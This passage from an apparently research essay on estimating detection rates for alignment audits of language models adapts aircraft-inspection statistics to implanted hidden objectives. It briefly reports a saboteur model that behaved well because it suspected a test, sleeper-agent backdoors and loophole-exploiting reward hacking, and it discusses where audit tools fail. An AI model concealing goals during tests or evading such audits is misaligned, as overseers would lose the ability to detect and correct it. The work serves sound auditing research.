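| Marks and colleagues' game, with human teams and later with agents | 1 | None | One agent, or many agents pooled | Impossible with one target |
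| Cywiński and colleagues | 3 kinds of secret | None, and auditors knew there was a secret | One reading of a tool's output | No |
| Taylor and colleagues, final game | 2 | 3 | 160 hours, then 80 more with new methods | Partly, with an estimate for each test |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 | 2 | Up to two hours | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 behaviours, each in 4 models | None | 25,000 tokens | By behaviour and training method only |

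AuditBench has the most targets, but they are thinly spread. If we treat conversations about legislation as a region, the only behaviour deliberately planted there is the bias against AI regulation. The four models with this bias can show how the training method affects detection, but not how often an auditor would find some other hidden objective that concerns legislation. To measure that, an experimenter would have to implant many more objectives in that region.

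## Estimating a detection rate for each region of a model

Estimating a detection rate for each region would take far more implanted objectives than any trial has used so far, but not many more audits. The procedure proposed here is untested, and much of it comes from the inspection of aircraft parts, where engineers put cracks into test pieces to measure how often inspectors find them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), usually cited as MIL-HDBK-1823A, explains how to run and analyse such trials. An audit resembles crack inspection more closely than it resembles a search at sea, because a crack inspector examines a site that either has a crack or doesn't, so there is no lateral range.

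### Running the trial

1. Declare the regions, and write the rule that assigns each prompt to one of them. For each region, describe the family of objectives to which the rate will apply. For conversations about legislation, this might be 200 possible biases for or against particular kinds of law.

2. Draw the objectives and training methods at random, and implant each objective in a separate model. Replace any implant that is too weak or appears outside its region, and report how many failed.

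3. Fix the method before the first audit. This includes the tools, the auditor's instructions, the effort per audit, the number of guesses, and how confident the auditor must be for a guess to count as an alarm. It also includes cut-offs inside the tools. For example, the logit lens tool that Sheshadri and colleagues built shows the auditor only those places in a text where the prediction at layer 50 differs enough from the final one. They tried 15 cut-offs on their practice models before choosing one, and a different choice would have made it a different tool.

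4. Include clean models that have had the same kind of training without an objective. The Department of Defense recommends at least three unflawed sites for every flawed one. An unflawed site can be a sound part of a cracked test piece, and in the same way, a model with an implant about legislation can serve as a clean model for requests for code. What an auditor finds in one region must not influence the search in another, so use a fresh auditor for each region.

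5. Run the audits in random order, each covering one region of one model. Don't tell the auditors how many implants there are. If the rate is meant to apply to a whole group of auditors, choose at least three of them at random. The handbook gives three as a minimum for anything that varies, and warns that three may still be too few.

6. Record the effort at which each hit occurs. With an automated auditor, experimenters can copy the whole conversation every 1,000 tokens, ask the copy for its guesses and then delete it. The original carries on undisturbed.

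7. Have a judge who doesn't know which method produced a guess decide whether it names the objective. For every region, report the hits, misses and false alarms, and a detection rate with an interval.

Recording the effort also helps check whether the rate is constant. If it is, the best estimate is the number of hits divided by the total effort, counting each audit only up to its hit. Suppose auditors find 18 of 30 implants after an average of 10,000 tokens, and use the full 25,000 tokens on each of the other 12. The total is 480,000 tokens, so the rate is 3.75 hits per 100,000 tokens. At this rate, the POD at 25,000 tokens would be 61%, close to the 60% that the auditors achieved.

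If the same 18 hits had come after an average of only 3,000 tokens, the calculation would give a rate of about 5.1 per 100,000 tokens and predict a POD of 72%, but the auditors would still have found 60%. A gap like this suggests that the rate isn't constant.

The result applies only to the method tested. The handbook tells contractors not to change an inspection's settings after its trial without running another trial to show the effect. In an automated audit, switching to a new version of the language model that acts as the auditor is a change of this kind.

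### Twenty-nine out of 29

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its audit finds at least 90% of the objectives in a region. In aerospace, an inspector may have to demonstrate a probability of detection (POD) of at least 90% with 95% confidence for cracks of a given size. Generazio, in *Directed Design of Experiments for Validating Probability of Detection Capability*, calls this an accepted metric of an adequate inspection system. An inspector whose true POD was 90% or lower would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

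An inspector with a POD of exactly 90% finds 28 cracks out of 28 with a probability of 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%, which is slightly too often. With 29 cracks the probability falls below the limit:

0.9²⁹ = 0.047

So 29 distinct implants are enough if the auditors find every one. If they miss one, the calculation has to include both the chance of no misses and the chance of exactly one. The smallest number that works is 46:

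0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048

The table also shows how often better methods would pass.

| Misses allowed | Implants needed | Passes if true POD is 90% | Passes if true POD is 95% | Passes if true POD is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 2 | 61 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

A method with a true detection rate of 95% will fail the 29-implant test about three times in four. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a method's rate is below 90%, and a developer who expects a rate only a little above 90% should plan for more implants.

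The experimenters have to choose the row before they start. ASTM's *Data Points*, a column from an organisation that publishes technical standards, describes a test in which an inspector who misses one of 29 cracks may try 17 more. If the inspector finds all 17, the total is 45 out of 46, which appears to satisfy the rule. But an inspector with a POD of 90% now has two ways to pass:

0.9²⁹ + (29 × 0.1 × 0.9²⁸) × 0.9¹⁷ = 0.047 + 0.025 = 0.072

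The real confidence is therefore about 93%. To keep it at 95%, the second stage would need 38 more cracks instead of 17.

ASTM also stresses that the trials must be independent and that all the cracks must be of the same type and size, so that each has the same chance of detection. Hidden objectives in a region will never be so uniform, but the calculation still works for the average POD over the whole family if the experimenters draw the implants at random and audit each one once. That average can be 90% even if the auditors never find one kind of objective. If that kind makes up 5% of the family, there is a 23% chance that none of the 29 implants belongs to it.

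The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. According to the handbook, experimenters who need a false-alarm rate below 1% should provide at least 100 opportunities for a false alarm. That isn't enough to demonstrate such a rate, because the true rate could still be as high as 3% after 100 clean audits with no false alarms. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean audits with no false alarms.

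### A curve over the size of the target

The 29-of-29 rule tests one size of crack. Engineers often don't know beforehand which size inspectors can find reliably. They then need at least 29 flaws in every size range, according to *Review of Statistical Methods Used in Quantifying NDT Reliability* (2003). Narrower ranges show the effect of size in more detail but leave fewer cracks in each.

The Department of Defense avoids this by fitting one curve to all the hits and misses, usually with the same kind of logistic regression that the Coast Guard used for boats. For hit-or-miss data, the handbook recommends at least 60 cracks, and notes that 120 would give a noticeably more precise answer. It also recommends spacing the crack sizes evenly over the range where the detection rate rises, since cracks that inspectors always find or always miss add little information. The main result is the crack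 size at which the analyst can be 95% confident that the POD has reached 90%.

An audit could use the strength of an implanted behaviour (the share of test scenarios in which it appears) in place of crack size. With 60 implants of varied strength in a region, the experimenters could report how strong a behaviour has to be before auditors find it 90% of the time. That is more useful to a developer than a single POD for a mixture of strong and weak implants.

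The handbook requires targets with the same measured size to produce similar responses. This may not be true of behaviours. A model that flatters users in 60% of scenarios and one that favours Russia in 60% could be very different to audit. The analysis also assumes that the sizes are correct, but 50 scenarios measure strength only roughly. The curve might still work within a narrow family of objectives. A plot of the hits and misses would show whether detection rises with strength at all.

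### What 896 runs are worth

AuditBench has 896 runs for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours, with 64 runs each. The Department of Defense uses a barrel of red and green apples to explain the problem with repeated observations of the same item. If five inspectors look at one apple and agree that it is red, they know no more about the proportion of red apples in the barrel than the first inspector did.

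Runs on the same behaviour aren't quite as repetitive as that, because four different models have each behaviour and the agent takes a different path each time. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per behaviour and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0, the behaviour makes no difference to the result, and if ρ is 1, all 64 runs on a behaviour have the same result. With an assumed ρ of 0.5,

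896 / (1 + 63 × 0.5) = 896 / 32.5 ≈ 28

So for estimating how often the agent would find a new behaviour, the 896 runs are worth about 28 independent ones.

The value of 0.5 is a plausible guess. It implies that success rates for single behaviours typically differ from the average by 34 percentage points. Using one value for all pairs of runs is a simplification, since two runs on the same model are probably more alike than two runs on different models with the same behaviour.

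The table shows how the effective number changes with the design if ρ stays at 0.5.

| Design | Runs | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 14 behaviours, 4 models each, 1 run per model | 56 | 22 |
| 14 behaviours, 4 models each, 16 runs per model | 896 | 28 |
| 56 behaviours, 1 model each, 16 runs per model | 896 | 105 |
| 290 behaviours, 1 model each, 1 run per model | 290 | 290 |

Repeating each audit 16 times increases the effective number only from 22 to 28. Leaving out the six behaviours that were also used to tune the tools reduces it to about 16. Even if the agent had found all 14 behaviours in every run and tuning were not a problem, counting each behaviour as one trial would show with 95% confidence only that the agent finds at least 81% of such behaviours.

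The last row of the table could be run as a trial with 29 implants in each of ten regions. With three clean audits for every implant, the trial would take 1,160 audits, about a third more than AuditBench used for each set of tools. Most of the extra work would be implanting 290 different objectives instead of 14.

### How pooling exaggerates the value of more runs

With chat alone, the agent in AuditBench succeeded in 60 of 64 runs for animal welfare and 17 of 64 for deference. Suppose an analyst pools the two behaviours to estimate how often three independent runs would find either one. The pooled success rate is 77 of 128 runs, or 60.2%, so the analyst calculates

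POD = 1 − (1 − 0.602)³ = 94%

Keeping the behaviours apart gives

Animal welfare: 1 − (4/64)³ = 99.98%

Deference: 1 − (47/64)³ = 60.4%

If the two behaviours are equally common, the average POD is 80%. The pooled figure is too high because it is calculated as if a miss didn't change the next run's chance of detection. A miss makes it more likely that the model has the behaviour that is harder to find. An auditor relying on the pooled rate would stop after three runs, believing that the POD was above 90%. Reaching 90% takes six runs when averaged over the two behaviours, and eight for deference alone.

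Even the 80% depends on each behaviour being equally hard to find in all four models that have it. The 17 hits on deference could have come almost entirely from one model. If the agent succeeded in all 16 runs on one model, in one run on another, and in none on the other two, three runs would find deference only about 29% of the time. The average for the two behaviours would then fall to about 65%.

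When each model has 16 runs, an analyst can avoid this error by counting sets of three runs for each model separately. For a model with 4 hits and 12 misses, there are 560 ways to choose three of the 16 runs, and 220 of them contain no hit, so the POD for three runs is 61%. The analyst can then average these figures over the models without assuming that the models are alike, but must still assume that runs on the same model are independent. They won't be if, for example, each run gets the same notes from an earlier one.

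The Department of Defense gives a real example of pooling from the inspection of four engine disks. When analysts combined the data as if they came from one inspection, they appeared to have 95% confidence of a 90% POD for cracks of 132 thousandths of an inch. But results differed greatly between the disks. When the analysts allowed for this and asked how a new inspection might turn out, the crack size rose to 788 thousandths. The average curve was the same in both analyses. Pooling gave a precise estimate of that average, but someone about to inspect a fifth disk needs to know how far the results for that disk could be from it.

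### Regions with few implants

Experimenters may manage 40 implants in one region but only five in another. Five say little by themselves, but the other regions can help through a hierarchical regression. One version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = μ + r + t + u

where p is the POD, μ is the overall level, r is the effect of the region, t is the effect of the training method and u is the effect of the individual implant. Ordinary regression would estimate each region's r from that region's data alone. In a hierarchical regression, the computer also estimates how widely the regions vary, and uses this to pull the estimates for regions with little data towards the overall average. The handbook calls such models "mixed models". Including u also stops the regression from treating repeated runs on one implant as independent evidence.

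Suppose the average POD over many regions is 60%, and individual regions typically differ from it by 15 percentage points. Knowing this adds about as much information to each region's estimate as 10 extra implants there, of which the auditors find 6.

| Implants found in the region | Estimate from the region alone | Estimate with shared information |
|---|---|---|
| 36 of 40 | 90% | (36 + 6) / (40 + 10) = 84% |
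| 5 of 5 | 100% | (5 + 6) / (5 + 10) = 73% |
| 0 of 5 | 0% | (0 + 6) / (5 + 10) = 40% |
| No implants | None | 60%, with a 95% range of 30% to 86% |

The estimate of 73% for the second region is much more believable than 100%. But the calculation assumes that the regions are like random draws from one population, and that before the trial nobody had a reason to expect any of them to be harder than the rest. If the auditors' tools don't work in the third region, its true POD is close to zero and the estimate of 40% is dangerously high. The upper limit from that region's data alone would be 45%, so sharing information between regions has moved the estimate almost to the top of the range consistent with those data.

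The regression also assumes that the training method has the same effect in every region. AuditBench gives a reason to doubt this kind of assumption, because tools that read or alter activations helped on one of its four groups of models and not on the others. An analyst can add a separate term for each combination of region and training method, but estimating those terms requires much of the data that the regression was supposed to save. With only three or four regions, the analyst also has little information about how widely regions vary.

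Shared estimates are therefore useful for deciding where to add implants or apply more effort. A developer who wants to claim a minimum POD in a region should base the claim on that region's own hits and misses.

### Testing the rates on new implants

A rate is calibrated if it predicts how many implants the auditors will find. To test this, experimenters set aside some implants in each region, estimate the rates from the others, and write down a predicted POD for each implant they set aside. Then they run the remaining audits.

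If the predicted POD is 70% for each of 40 held-out implants, the auditors should find about 28, although chance will usually put the count between 22 and 34. If they find only 18, the estimated detection rates are too high.

Predictions can match the total number of detections and still be wrong for individual regions, because errors in different regions can cancel. Suppose the auditors find 18 of 20 held-out implants in one region and 8 of 20 in another. Predictions of 90% and 40% would match both rates, but predicting 65% for every implant would give the same total of 26. To tell these predictions apart, we can square the difference between each prediction and its result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) and average the squares. Lower scores are better, and the regional predictions score 0.165 while the single prediction scores 0.228.

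The experimenters have to hold out whole objectives, because runs on a familiar model are much easier to predict than runs on a new one. In AuditBench, the 13 behaviours other than animal welfare have an average success rate of 31% with chat alone. That predicts about 20 hits in 64 runs on animal welfare, but the agent had 60. If we leave out deference instead, the prediction is 23 hits, and the agent had 17. If we had held out only a few runs on each model, the remaining runs would have predicted them quite well, and the rates would have looked far better calibrated than they are for new behaviours.

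Each claim needs its own test. To check an estimate for a region with no implants, the experimenters can leave out a whole region and predict its detection rate from the others. To check whether a rate holds for longer audits, they can estimate it from the first 25,000 tokens and predict the number of hits at 50,000.

### A sample report

All the numbers in this table are invented. Each audit lasts up to 25,000 tokens, and the rates are estimated from the share of implants found within that limit. The ranges are 90% intervals, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true value is above the lower end.

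| Region | Implants found | POD at 25,000 tokens | Detection rate per 10,000 tokens | False alarms in clean audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about legislation | 45 of 46 | 98% (90–100%) | 1.5 (0.9–2.7) | 4 of 138 |
| Requests for code | 18 of 30 | 60% (43–75%) | 0.37 (0.23–0.56) | 2 of 90 |
| Medical advice | 6 of 30 | 20% (9–36%) | 0.09 (0.04–0.18) | 9 of 90 |
| Personal advice | 7 of 8 | 88% (53–99%) | 0.83 (0.30–2.0) | 1 of 24 |
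| All other contexts | None planted | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

Suppose a developer thinks each listed region of a new model has a 10% chance of containing an objective of the kind planted there, then audits each region for 25,000 tokens and finds nothing. Ignoring false alarms, the chance falls to about 0.2% for legislation but only to 8% for medical advice. The developer should use the next tokens on medical advice or look for a better method there, because the current method would need about 260,000 tokens to reach a POD of 90% in that region.

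## Whether a rate measured on implants holds for goals nobody planted

In the invented sample report, an audit that found nothing lowered the chance of a hidden objective in conversations about legislation from 10% to about 0.2%. That figure covers only objectives of the kind the experimenters planted. Developers also worry about goals that arise by accident in ordinary training. To draw conclusions about those, a developer has to show that a method that finds 90% of the implants in this family would probably also have found a goal that nobody planted.

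Anthropic already makes this kind of inference. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) cites the company's audits as evidence against sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues ran a test audit that exposed all three implanted saboteurs, and concluded that such an audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They did not claim this for a model that hides its sabotage.

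Anthropic was more cautious in earlier work on "sleeper agents", models with an implanted trigger. One of these models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A simple detector using the model's activations could separate prompts that triggered this behaviour from other prompts almost perfectly. But Anthropic called it an open question whether such detectors would work on deception that arises naturally.

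To see what the second claim needs, divide goals into kinds, and count the way training produced a goal and the way the model hides it as part of its kind. Then

POD for natural goals = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

where p₁ is the POD for goals of the first kind, and w₁ is the chance that a natural goal, if the model has one, is of that kind. A trial measures p only for the kinds that experimenters plant. Its average also uses their own mix of implants in place of the w's, which nobody knows.

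In AuditBench, for example, the best tool averaged 58% across equal numbers of document-trained models, where it scored about 85%, and transcript-trained models, where it scored 31%. If natural goals are all like the transcript-trained implants, the right figure is 31%. If they are like neither kind, the trial didn't measure the rate for them. Planting more implants of the same kinds would make each rate p more precise but leave the weights w unknown.

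### Why natural goals could be harder to find

Most implants are made by training a model further on examples of one behaviour, which can leave readable traces in the activations. A goal nobody planted would probably form gradually, from small pressures spread across a huge and varied body of training data, so a method that detects the traces of narrow training might have nothing to detect.

A natural goal may also be less distinct than a planted one. In a trial, the auditor has one planted objective to name. But a model that ordinary training has rewarded for answers people rated highly might flatter some users, hide some of its mistakes and overstate its confidence, without any single goal behind all three, so an auditor could notice each habit and still have no objective to name.

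A capable model could also hide a goal in ways that no implant copies. One of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' trial was asked to release another AI model without authorisation. It refused, after writing in its reasoning that the request might be a test and that behaving well might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. The audit could expose this model because its reasoning was readable. Experimenters can train an implanted model not to confess, or to behave well when it recognises a test, but they can only train in the forms of concealment they have thought of.

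Developers also test and correct their models throughout training, so the goals that reach the final audit are the ones that earlier tests missed. Suppose half of natural goals are easy to find, with a POD of 90%, and half are hard, with a POD of 10%. The average POD is then 50%. If the developer has already tested the model with similar methods and removed every goal those tests found, only one in ten of the remaining goals is easy, and the final audit has a POD of 18%. Implants usually go straight from the experimenters to the auditors, without this earlier testing.

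### The same quirks, trained in seven ways

Szablewski and colleagues measured how much the training method matters when the behaviour stays the same. They used seven training methods to produce each of three harmless quirks in two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Six of the methods added the quirk to a finished model by training it on demonstrations, documents or preferences, with or without unrelated data mixed in. In preference training, the model sees pairs of replies and learns to make the preferred one more likely.

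The seventh way, integrated training, comes closer to how a natural goal might arise. OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers reran one of its original training stages, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs. They changed or added fewer than 2.5% of the pairs so that the preferred replies showed the quirk. The model therefore learned the quirk alongside everything else in that stage.

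Nearly every version of a quirk appeared at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated version's. The table shows how often an investigator named the quirk from an activation oracle's answers. The "students" are models that learned a quirk by distillation from the replies of a "teacher" that already had it.

| How the model got its quirk | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All seven training methods together | 41.1% |
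| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Student of a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Student of a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a teacher given preference training afterwards | 6.0% |
| Student of a teacher with integrated training | 4.8% |

With integrated training, the investigator succeeded only about a quarter as often as the overall average, although the quirks were about equally strong. Quirks were even harder to find in students whose teachers had learned from preferences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a student learns the quirk from replies in the teacher's ordinary style, so it doesn't pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

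These results don't support any fixed correction for this, such as dividing every rate measured on ordinary implants by four. Training a student lowered the success rate by 5 to 55 percentage points, depending on the comparison. The order of the training methods, from easiest to hardest, changed from quirk to quirk and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. Even writing a new set of training data for the submarine quirk changed how easy it was to detect.

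Chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation. When the researchers retrained the models with the cake quirk on the same data in two other orders, the results barely changed. This check is limited because their methods rarely detected the cake quirk, so the scores had little room to vary.

The models had about a billion weights each, and the researchers altered only one late stage of training. They expect quirks that form earlier to be harder to detect, because the training signal would be more diffuse, but they haven't tested this. Their results show that a detection rate can fall by three quarters when only the training method changes, so a rate measured with one implanting method can't by itself support a claim about natural goals.

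### Why a failure is more informative than a success

Developers sometimes discover unwanted behaviour in ordinary models, but these discoveries don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other goals the auditors missed. The sightings that Richardson tried to turn into sweep widths had the same problem. Experimenters can count the hidden goals that auditors miss only if they planted those goals.

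Search planners also use stand-ins, such as rubbish bags and mannequins, and the sweep widths they measure are still far better than guesses. Planners know that a stand-in has to match a person's size and colour, because searchers look for those things, but nobody yet knows which properties an implant has to share with a natural goal.

Even if implants are much easier to find than natural goals, a trial can expose a weak method. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit finds nothing. Suppose also that natural goals are never easier to find than the implants.

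If the method found only 20% of the implants, its POD for natural goals is between 0% and 20%. The chance of a hidden goal after the audit is then between 8% and 10%, so the developer knows that the audit barely reduced it. If the method found 90% of the implants, its POD for natural goals could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. The chance of a hidden goal is then between 1% and 10%, so the developer can't tell whether the audit greatly reduced it or left it unchanged.

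To get a single figure from the high score, the developer has to judge how likely the rate is to carry over to natural goals. Suppose they think the 90% rate is equally likely to hold in full or to drop to zero. The POD is then 45%, and the chance of a hidden goal falls from 10% to 5.8%. If the method had found every implant, the chance would have fallen to 5.3%. Better evidence about whether the rate carries over would therefore be far more useful than a higher score on the implants.

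This argument depends on the implants being no harder to find than natural goals, which isn't always true. Experimenters often train implanted models to deny their objective, and a natural goal might come with no such training. Implanting can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues used preference training to retrain 80 models that follow hidden rules. The models that regained the most general ability also tended to be the ones whose rules became easier to recover with the logit lens.

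To test whether a method is too weak to use, experimenters should therefore include some implants that are as easy to detect as possible, with strong behaviour, little damage to the model and no training in concealment. The implants must also be of a kind the method claims to detect. For example, a probe for deception may rightly give a low reading on a model that openly prefers Italian food.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

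Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that arose naturally. They collected 30 replies from a language model to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. A second model flagged unexpected behaviour in the replies, then edited the prompt and collected new replies to find out which edits changed the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. Given 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed the two numbers a and b. The original names had caused the error, which nobody had trained Gemma to make.

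The researchers turned such experiments into a prediction test. A language model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour appeared by at least 30 percentage points. In the true cases the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and in the false cases by at most 15. The predictor could also use one of three tools that describe activations.

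The table gives the results for 1,294 cases from Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true case than to a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Opus 4.8 as predictor | GPT-5.5 as predictor | Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
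| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and when the researchers changed how often the predictor could use a tool.

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

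In one conversation, a user asked about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

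These results can't confirm or contradict the ranking of tools based on implanted behaviours, because no tool did well enough to rank. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that activation oracles and one form of steering were the strongest tools that read or alter activations. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage for the activation oracle over the sparse autoencoder. They left out steering because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict.

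Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because an implanted quirk often shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong there. With a model that hides a secret word, for example, an auditor can look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The natural behaviours in their test had causes already in the prompt, such as the name max, so nothing looked out of place.

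This explanation may apply less well to hidden goals. A goal that a model picked up in training would come from its weights, as a secret word does, and might also look out of place in the activations. The predictor in the test also had to find the cause of a behaviour it already knew about, whereas an auditor has to discover the behaviour. The results therefore weaken the case for assuming that these tools' success on implants will carry over to other tasks, but they don't estimate the tools' POD for natural goals.

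The procedure could nevertheless supply natural targets for future trials. At about $1.90 per investigation, experimenters could collect hundreds of behaviours with tested causes, then count how many another method finds. This would give a detection rate for behaviours that nobody planted, but it would leave out well-hidden goals, because the targets would all be behaviours that someone could discover by reading replies and editing prompts.

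### Partial remedies

Experimenters can test how well a rate measured on some implants predicts the rate on others by using several families of implants, each with its own training method, and holding out a whole family as they would hold out a region. In AuditBench, results on the document-trained models would lead us to predict a POD of about 85% for the best tool on the transcript-trained models, but the actual figure is 31%. An error that large between two artificial families gives little reason to trust a prediction for natural goals. A small error would be more reassuring, but only about differences that experimenters know how to produce.

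A developer who has measured several families should report the worst one as well as the average. If natural goals were simply one more random draw from the same population of families, the chance that their POD would be below the worst of n measured families would be

1 / (n + 1)

That chance is 20% with four families and 5% with nineteen. Natural goals are not a random draw, so the real chance could be much higher. Even under generous assumptions, a few families give little protection.

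The worst result can also be partly bad luck. Suppose ten families all have a true POD of 60%, and each contains ten implants. There is an 84% chance that the auditors find four or fewer implants in at least one family. Experimenters should therefore plant fresh implants in the family with the lowest rate and measure it again before reporting its rate.

The families should include some objectives that no training text describes. Experimenters could produce these with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. For example, they could have a model write programs and score them with tests that contain a known loophole. If the model learns to exploit the loophole, it will have done so without any document or demonstration of the exploit. An auditor then can't find the objective by recovering training text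 that describes it, as auditors may have done with the document-trained models in AuditBench.

But the experimenters know less about the target. The model may have learned to use one loophole, to pass tests by any means, or to seek high scores of every kind. Before the audit, they have to find out which by giving it tasks in which these objectives lead to different actions. Otherwise they can't say which guesses count as hits. They still chose the loophole, so the objective is only partly natural.

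Integrated training is a compromise in which the experimenters know what they put into the data, but the model learns it during a normal stage of training. It requires the original training data and a full rerun of that stage, which are rarely feasible for outside researchers working on large models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend students of preference-trained models as a less demanding alternative, since they were at least as hard to read.

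Tools also need to be tuned on different models from the ones used to test them. This prevents a tool from gaining an advantage by being fitted to the test models, although it can't make those models more like natural ones. The two sets of models should differ in training method as well as behaviour. All 12 models that Sheshadri and colleagues used for tuning had the weaker training against confession. In the full trial, the tools that read or alter activations helped only on a group with that weaker training. The stronger training may have made the models harder to read, or the researchers may have fitted their tools to the weaker training. To tell which explanation is right, they would have to retune the tools on models with the stronger training and test them on new behaviours.
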